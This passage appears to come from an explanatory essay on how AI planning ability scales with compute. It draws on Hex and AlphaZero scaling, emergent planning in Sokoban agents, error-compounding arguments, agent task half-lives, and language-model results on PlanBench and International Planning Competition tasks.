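The training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size. At that rate, a program with just enough compute for perfect play on a 9 × 9 board could play perfectly on 11 × 11 with a hundredfold increase, since two steps take 7² = 49 times the compute, and on 12 × 12 with a thousandfold increase, since three steps take 7³ = 343 times. A 13 × 13 board would need 2,401 times as much. These figures assume that the sevenfold rise continues beyond the largest board that Jones tested.

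A thousandfold increase in compute extends perfect play in Hex by only three or four board sizes, because the game gets harder so quickly as the board grows. The growth of the search tree causes this difficulty, and it is the main reason extra compute brings limited progress on longer problems. However, a program could beat every human on a board where it still makes mistakes.

#### Trading training for search

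Jones also varied how much the trained programs searched during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. More search made the programs stronger at every stage of training. On the 9 × 9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search at the same playing strength. The table applies this trade-off in both directions.

| Increase in one kind of compute | Search it replaces, if spent on training | Training it replaces, if spent on search |
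|---|---|---|
| 10× | 15× | 7× |
| 100× | 225× | 50× |
| 1,000× | 3,375× | 355× |

A fifteenfold increase in search replaces a tenfold increase in training, so a tenfold increase in search replaces about a sevenfold increase in training (log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85, and 10^0.85 ≈ 7).

A thousandfold increase in training is three tenfold increases, each of which replaces 15 times as much search, so together they replace 15³ = 3,375 times as much. But no program can search fewer than one position per move, and a program that searches 512 positions reaches that limit after about a 200-fold increase in training. The figure of 3,375 is therefore an extrapolation, and applies only to programs that start with at least that many positions per move.

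Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions in every position that might arise.

Whether to spend more on training or on search depends on how often people use the program. Training ten times as much adds nine times the original training bill, and saves 14/15 of all later spending on search. It saves money overall if the expected spending on search without the extra training exceeds 9 / (14/15), or about 9.6, times the original training bill. Searching longer makes more sense for a program that makes a few very valuable decisions.

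The gain from extra compute differs between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters. By their formula, playing strength in both games rose by about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, less than half the rate in Hex. They don't know whether the games or the network designs explain the gap. They also found that a network's prediction error on positions with known solutions poorly predicted how well it played. Forecasts of planning ability based on a language model's loss face the same problem.

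To play as well without search as it did with search, AlphaGo Zero's network would have needed about 10^(2,130/500) ≈ 18,000 times as much training at the Hex rate, and billions of times as much at the Connect Four rate. Neither rate comes from Go, but both suggest that a thousandfold increase in training would not have been enough.

It is unclear whether language models have a similar exchange rate. In January 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues) predicted one but reported little evidence for it, because the experiments are so expensive. The paper cites one small study on school mathematics problems, in which a model initially scored 41.4%. More training alone raised the score to 47.9%, search alone raised it to 51.9%, and both together raised it to 56.5%.

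### Planning inside a network

AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search procedure, so training improved a planner that already existed. Experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, suggest that training can also create a planner without a hand-written search procedure.

In the version of Sokoban that researchers use, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. An agent that doesn't plan beyond its next move soon gets stuck. In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind built a network that repeats its internal computation several times before each move. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, and trained it only by reinforcement learning. It still solved levels well, and did better with extra computation.

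Good results don't prove that the agent plans, since it might have learned many rules of thumb instead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of this type. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the grid and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved.

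The routes grew as the network repeated its computation. Several grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, much as in a search from both ends. When an obvious route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one or sent the box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of a level, and its internal plan became more accurate during those steps.

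To check that the plans guide the agent, the researchers altered them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. When they changed the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

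This ability appeared during training, as more compute turned an agent that didn't plan into one that did, with no change of method. Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million steps of the first 50 million and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time its internal plans became readable. The plans also adapted when walls appeared or vanished partway through a level, or when a level had more boxes than any in training, which is a modest form of robust planning.

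The network's design helped, though. Each part of its memory corresponds to a square of the grid, and the network repeats the same computation, so it suits a search that spreads from square to square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What ordinary planning lacks

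All these games have exact rules, so a move works the same way every time, apart from any chance added by dice or hidden cards. Each game runs on a computer, which gives developers a perfect simulator. A program can try a move, see the result and start again without risk. The score is clear, and the program can practise as often as the compute allows.

Planning the opening of a new warehouse differs from playing a game because nobody can write down exactly how suppliers, staff and local officials will react. A simulation would have to guess at those reactions, and a program that searched it thoroughly might find a plan that works only because of a wrong guess. The managers may disagree about whether the opening was a success, and they may not know for a year. They also can't open the same warehouse ten thousand times to compare plans. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington made a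 similar point about AlphaGo Zero when he contrasted Go's defined rules with a busy street full of unpredictable pedestrians (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

Some of these differences matter less than others. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, matched it at Go and chess without using the rules in its search, by learning to predict what its moves would lead to. Poker and Dota 2 programs coped with hidden information. But every program here had a clear score and a huge amount of practice, or used the results of a program that did.

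Software and mathematics come closest to those conditions, because tests and proof checkers can score an attempt within minutes. In other work, practice is the hardest thing to get from more compute. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of Dota would be enough time for 180,000 consecutive three-month projects. Faster chips shorten a simulated game but not a real three-month project. Language models may need far less practice, because they start from a vast record of what people have done, much as AlphaStar started from human games.

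## How far a thousandfold increase reaches as problems grow

In Hex, a thousandfold increase in compute extends perfect play by only three or four board sizes. Whether planning in general works the same way depends on how quickly problems get harder as they get longer. Most arguments about this rely on one of two short calculations. If planning is a search through possible action sequences, a thousand times more compute extends the plan by a few steps. If a plan is a series of steps that must all succeed, the same compute might make it twice as long or thirty times as long, depending on a number that nobody knows for planning.

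### How deep a search can go

A planner that has b choices at every step and tries every sequence of d steps must try b^d sequences. With F times more compute, it can try F times as many, so it can search log F / log b steps deeper, whatever depth it could reach before.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. If a program searches every line, a thousandfold increase in compute lets it look log 1,000 / log 35 = 1.9 moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Chess programs search deeper by skipping lines that can't affect their decision. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the ideal case, this technique (alpha-beta pruning) reduces the effective number of choices to the square root of 35, or 5.9, and a thousandfold increase then adds 3.9 moves.

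| Effective choices per step | Steps added by 100× | Steps added by 1,000× | Depth within a billion sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (chess, all moves) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 5.9 (chess, ideal pruning) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 48 | 72 | 217 |

A planner with 1.1 effective choices per step faces the equivalent of only one two-way choice every seven steps. With a budget of a billion sequences, narrowing the effective choices per step from 2 to 1.1 lets it plan 217 steps ahead instead of 30. Searching 217 steps by brute force, with two choices at each, would take 2¹⁸⁷, or about 10⁵⁶, times as much compute.

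Good judgement about which branches to try therefore helps far more than raw search, and developers can use compute to train it. AlphaZero's trained network let it beat Stockfish while examining about a nine-hundredth as many positions. The formula understates what a thousandfold increase can do if some of the compute goes into training, but it doesn't show how much the judgement would improve.

Ignoring most branches is also risky, because the planner may ignore the right one. If it has a 99.9% chance of considering the right action at each step, the chance that it does so at every step of a 72-step plan is 0.999⁷² = 93%. At 99% per step, that falls to 48%.

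Counting sequences can also exaggerate the difficulty, because many sequences lead to the same state, and a program that remembers the states it has visited needs to examine each one only once. In the truck puzzle, every additional package triples the number of states, so a thousandfold increase in compute allows about six more packages (log 1,000 / log 3 ≈ 6.3). But if the route doesn't have to be the shortest, a program can plan the delivery of a thousand packages with hardly any search by having the truck fetch them one at a time.

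### What complexity theory rules out

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (like n² or n³, rather than 2ⁿ), however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, every planning algorithm has some problems on which its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

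Some planning problems are hard because even the shortest plan is very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is about a million for 20 discs and a billion for 30. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore lets a planner handle only about ten more discs, even if it never considers a wrong move.

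However, Bylander's theorem is about the worst case. It covers every problem that can be written in the planning language, including problems built to be hard, and a company's deliveries may look nothing like those. It applies equally to people, classical planners and language models, so it isn't evidence that language models in particular lack something. A planner can also be very useful without finding the best plan.

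Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, shows how much easier planning becomes when any plan will do. A robot arm rearranges towers of blocks by moving one block at a time. To find some plan, the planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, so a thousand times more compute handles roughly a thousand times as many blocks. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so researchers believe no method can always find it quickly. It is hard because blocks can obstruct each other. The arm then has to put some of them aside temporarily, and finding the smallest set that frees the rest can mean trying a great many combinations.

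Some problems with a huge number of possible plans can be split into parts that are easy to solve. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems in which no tower contained more than one block that mattered for the goal. In one problem, 50 blocks stood in six towers, and the model had to put one block on top of another. Seven blocks covered the first and three covered the second. Removing a covering block takes two actions, as does the final placement, so the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3 + 1) = 22 actions. With about six choices per action, there are roughly 10¹⁷ sequences of that length, but a planner that treats each tower separately can ignore nearly all of them.

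Gemini 3 Pro appears to have treated each tower as a separate problem. The summaries of its reasoning list the blocks above each target, and it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. It found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. The classical planner LAMA, which accepts plans that are longer than necessary, failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans beyond about 25 goal blocks. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the towers no longer formed separate problems, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%.

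At a constant 47 tokens per action, a thousand times more reasoning would cover a plan a thousand times longer if the model made no mistakes, but it failed more often as the problems grew.

Extra constraints can also make an easily decomposed problem harder to split into parts. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which an agent can reach a red ball in four actions. If it must never unlock the green door, and must also move a box from the room where it starts to another room, the shortest plan has 14 actions. GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 all did worse as the number of constraints grew, while a classical planner found the shortest plans orders of magnitude faster than the language models planned. Those language models are older than Gemini 3 Pro, so the two studies don't show which kind of planner would do better on the same problems today.

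### When every step has to succeed

A planner that commits to one action at a time can fail at any step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. It succeeds half the time when n is ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 0.69 / (1 − p) when p is near 1. That gives about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a benchmark score but allows plans ten times longer.

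If the error rate 1 − p falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is compute, plan length grows in proportion to C^a.

| Exponent a | Plans lengthen with 100× by | Plans lengthen with 1,000× by | 69 steps become, with 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2 times | 138 |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 8 times | about 550 |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 32 times | about 2,200 |

Much of the disagreement about scaling is about which row applies. GPT-3's loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.048, and if planning errors fell that slowly, a thousandfold increase in compute would lengthen plans by only 39%. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and errors in one skill can fall much faster or hardly at all.

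In this calculation, more compute multiplies the length of the plans a planner can manage, while in brute-force search it adds a fixed number of steps. With a = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in compute takes a planner from 1,000 steps to about 8,000. The same increase gives a brute-force searcher with two choices per step about ten more steps, however many it could already search.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

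Yann LeCun has used the same formula to argue against language models. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still saying in September 2025 that these models are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) makes a related argument, with proofs for simplified tasks that repeat the same operation.

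If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time. Yet reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before giving a correct answer. Under the formula, e would have to be below 0.007% for half of such answers to be correct. Either these models almost never make a mistake or one of the assumptions is wrong.

Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

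If a model catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, plans can be ten times longer at the same raw error rate. Reasoning models do correct themselves, but how much this helps also depends on whether the task allows mistakes to be undone. A driver who goes to the wrong city can turn round, but a Sokoban player can't pull a box out of a corner. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that a text can drift away from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

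Errors also matter more in some places than in others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turning points, and n − k others that the surrounding text makes easy to predict. If the easy tokens are almost always right, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about (1 − e)ᵏ, instead of the (1 − e)ⁿ in LeCun's formula. With a 1% error rate on each key token, an answer of 10,000 tokens, 100 of them key, would be correct 37% of the time, whereas LeCun's formula gives practically zero.

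Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than n, perhaps as the square root of n, and may even stop growing. They combine other people's results and haven't measured k and the error rates together on any benchmark. One of those results is that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stays the same as texts get longer, k grows in proportion to n, and success still falls exponentially, though eleven times more slowly. A fixed share seems more realistic for planning, since a delivery plan with ten times as many packages has about ten times as many decisions.

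Experiments on long, repetitive calculations show that errors aren't independent, but not all the results give reason for optimism. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three language models on eight tasks, including list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, with 200,000 prompts. LeCun's formula, which assumes independent errors, fitted poorly. They suggest instead that small errors in the model's attention to earlier text add up, and that an answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly err. With two such directions, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)), where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that gave the same 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and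 40% at 200.

Correlated errors therefore help on short tasks and can hurt on longer ones. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou and Zhou, 2025) likewise found that accuracy fell faster than exponentially on repetitive tasks, with a sharp drop around a characteristic length. For every model and task studied, it rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent. Long plans can still fail even if LeCun's assumption of independent errors is false.

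All of these formulas assume that the model has learned the right steps and only sometimes makes a mistake. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that in some tasks training never teaches the model the right step at all. In one such task, several paths lead out from a central point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Choosing which path to enter is the hard step, because the model has to trace back from the goal. During ordinary training the model is given the correct path so far, so it can predict every later step by following that path, and it may never learn how to choose. A model that guessed among five paths would be right one time in five, and lowering its error rate on the later, easy steps wouldn't improve that.

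Blocksworld towers have the same shape, with the table at the centre, and Gemini 3 Pro handled them well. It could trace each tower in its reasoning before choosing the first action, which suggests that reasoning at length can avoid this failure.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to get a total wrong within 15 turns.

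Larger models lasted much longer, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off with size. But each model's accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. One explanation is that these models learned to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is more mistakes.

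Scaling up fixed only part of this problem. When the record of earlier answers was correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so scale had largely solved the difficulty with long inputs. But the same models still got worse when the record contained errors. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old answers from the record also helped.

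The researchers then measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about 0.01% per step. DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without written reasoning, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, did more than 100. Taking a majority vote over several short attempts helped very little.

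This is evidence that scaling up 2023 methods would have left an important weakness in place. The methods available in 2025 already include the remedy, and more compute allows more of it. However, the test doesn't involve choosing a plan, and adding numbers is much simpler than running a project.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the idea of compounding failure to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and recorded how long each task takes a skilled person. Ord noticed that the results fit quite well with the assumption that an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute of human work a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Each agent then has a half-life, the task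 length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-day tasks succeeds at 25% of two-day tasks.

The model also implies that agents can reach higher reliability only on much shorter tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio of about a quarter is close to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

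People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would allow. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a more flexible curve. In this curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/T)^k), where T is the task length at which the chance is 50%. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and seems to fall as a task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted value of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

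| Failure rate | Success on tasks 10 times the 50% length | Length for 99% success, as a share of the 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.1% | 1/69 |
| Fitted to AI agents (k = 0.6) | 6% | 1/1,160 |
| Fitted to people (k = 0.37) | 20% | 1/93,000 |

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about nine minutes under the constant model, or about 30 seconds with k = 0.6. Ord regards lengths at 99% reliability as "deeply uncertain", because the curve METR uses fits slightly better and gives a length about 20 times that of the new curve. He also notes that k changed little as models improved. Their overall failure rate fell instead, which lengthens the tasks they can complete by the same factor at every level of reliability.

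The failure rate may only appear to fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Success is then 72% on one-hour tasks, 25% on ten-hour tasks and 23% on eleven-hour tasks. An analyst who treated these figures as one agent's progress through a single task would wrongly conclude that 28% of attempts fail in the first hour but only 7% of the survivors fail in the eleventh. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when the fitted k is below 1, success rates at different task lengths can't rule out a constant or even a rising failure rate within tasks.

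Running an agent several times on the same task helps show whether it failed because the task is hard or because of bad luck. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on, and some evidence that they rise for five leading models in the older data. This interpretation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

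Zhao tested that assumption on a chain of small calculations, each of which used the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In the same comparison on gpt-oss-20b, with 48 and 96 steps, the share of correct runs dropped by 31.5 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers the model had to read. Zhao tested only two small models on one artificial task, but the result gives a reason to expect long plans to fail more often than the error rate on short ones would suggest.

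When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Dividing a plan into checked stages also limits how much work must be repeated after a mistake. If a plan has 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, a planner that checks only at the end and starts again after any failure needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. A planner that checks its work after every 100 steps and repeats only the failed stage needs about 2,700 steps. This reduces the number of steps more than 8,000-fold without improving the model, but it requires a reliable check at each stage and a way to undo mistakes.

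## Language models on formal planning problems

Planning researchers write formal problems in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), specifying the objects, the starting facts, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. A program called a validator can then check automatically whether a plan works. In 2023, the best language models failed most block-stacking problems with five blocks or fewer. By early 2026, a language model had solved slightly more of a hard test set than the winners of the field's competition for planning programs. How much of that improvement came from compute is less clear.

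### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

Many early claims that language models could plan came from everyday tasks, where a model might recall a sensible plan instead of working one out. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a stricter test. Its main set contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 actions. The prompt explains the rules in English, usually shows one solved example, and then gives a new problem. A program turns the model's answer back into formal actions and checks whether they solve the problem.

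Any valid plan counts as correct, even if it uses more actions than necessary. In one problem, a yellow block sat on an orange one and a red block sat on a blue one, and the goal was to have orange on top of red. GPT-4 put yellow on the table, needlessly moved red to the table, and then stacked orange on red. The plan counted as correct even though it took six actions instead of four.

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems, and InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8%. When given a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting arrangement of blocks, GPT-4 was right only 31.8% of the time. To test replanning, the researchers ran part of a plan until the robot hand was holding a block, moved that block onto another block, and asked the model for a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.1% of cases. This is one of the few formal tests of what a model does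 after something goes wrong, and most later studies have left it out.

PlanBench also has obfuscated tasks, which replace names such as "block" and "unstack" with misleading words (a version called Mystery Blocksworld) or random strings. The new names don't make the tasks harder for a classical planner, because it never uses the names' meanings. But the language models of 2023 and 2024 solved almost none of the obfuscated tasks. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back to the originals.

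In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it and compared it with older models in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The scores below are for prompts without a solved example.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | $1.80 |
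| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | $0.65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% | $1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not given |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | $42.12 |

PlanBench had been public for two years, so o1-preview might have seen the disguised words in training. The researchers therefore disguised the problems with random strings instead, and the model still solved 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added a delivery domain with trucks and planes, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with random strings.

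o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. When given 100 small problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

Each answer from o1-preview cost about 65 times as much as one from GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved every problem in the main set, taking about a quarter of a second for each on a personal computer. Even so, Kambhampati and his colleagues, who had described earlier language models as approximate retrievers, called o1 an approximate reasoner.

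### Against the competition winners

By 2025, problems with five blocks were too easy to separate the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised in 2026 to include newer models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in total, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 actions.

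Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write a program or call a planner. A validator checked every plan, and any valid plan counted. The three classical planners each had 30 minutes per task on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is an older standard.

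GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 20, and GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, 227 for DecStar and 204 for LAMA.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
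| Childsnack (making sandwiches around allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (sampling a planet's surface) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
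| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead depends on Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats a similar pattern many times. In the other six domains, it solved 156 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 181. It trailed Scorpion Maidu most in Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, and scored lowest in Sokoban, where it solved a third of the tasks. The classical planners also have different strengths, and running all three on every task would solve at least 253.

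A lead of 11 tasks could also be partly luck, since each model tried each task once. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous version, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random ones, a difference probably due to chance. The overall result could fairly be called a draw. That is still a very large change from 2023, and the models achieved it without any search program. Several of their valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the lift domain.

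Random names lowered the older models' scores far more than the newer models'. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved tasks to none and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, while GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its total and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. However, Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that, despite the random names, it consistently recognised four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, for example because something on a grid was pushing things around, and never recognised the other four.

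Gemini's high score doesn't seem to come from recognising familiar puzzles. Without meaningful names, its total fell by seven tasks in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and by seven in the four it didn't, from 141 to 134. If it had depended on remembering the puzzles, it should have lost much more in the second group. It did reason for longer without the names, and on some tasks it reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

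The comparison does not account for computing resources or energy use. The classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues put the language models' energy use orders of magnitude higher than the planners'. A classical planner is therefore the better choice for a problem already written in PDDL. The language models' results still matter because the same model can also read a problem that nobody has formalised.

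### Finding the shortest plan

Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves Blocksworld by first putting every block on the table, which needs little foresight but can waste moves. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro handled one tower at a time. They concluded that it follows the theoretical minimum number of moves with "near-perfect precision" on problems that defeat classical planners. Many of its correct plans fit that description, but it failed on most of the problems.

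| Problem type | Problems | Valid plans, Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest possible, Gemini 3 Pro | Valid plans, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block, ever higher towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| One goal block per tower, ever more towers | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Towers, heights and goals all growing | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Two goal blocks per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Gemini produced valid plans for 61 of the 174 problems, or 35%. The paper's main text gives success rates of about 58% for the two types of problem with many goal blocks, but these detailed results give 33% and 36%. Much of the failure is due to the size of the problems, which the researchers kept increasing until none were solved. At the largest sizes, the model's plans sometimes stopped far too early. It wrote a plan of 16 actions for a problem with 207 towers that needs 1,614.

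With two goal blocks in each tower, the planner has to alternate between towers, and the shortest plan stacks some blocks directly instead of putting them on the table first. Gemini usually did not stack them directly, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. On the problems with eight and ten towers, LAMA found the shortest plan but Gemini did not. From 12 to 20 towers, Gemini's plans were shorter than LAMA's, and beyond 20 towers LAMA found no plans.

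Bohnet and colleagues gave LAMA only 60 seconds per problem. Corrêa and colleagues gave it 30 minutes, and it solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld tasks. The "hard wall" LAMA hit in Bohnet and colleagues' test is therefore partly a time limit, though search programs usually improve only slowly with extra time. That test also favoured planners that exploit the special structure of the problems. The researchers had a formula for the length of the shortest plan, and a short program could use the same reasoning to produce the plan itself. Gemini had to find that procedure on its own, which is impressive, but LAMA is built to work in any domain and doesn't look for it.

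The researchers also rewrote the first three types of problem as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks, towers or a table. Gemini solved 41 of these 124 problems, compared with 43 in their original form. This agrees with Corrêa and colleagues' finding that familiar names mattered much less by this generation of models.

### Tests that models still fail

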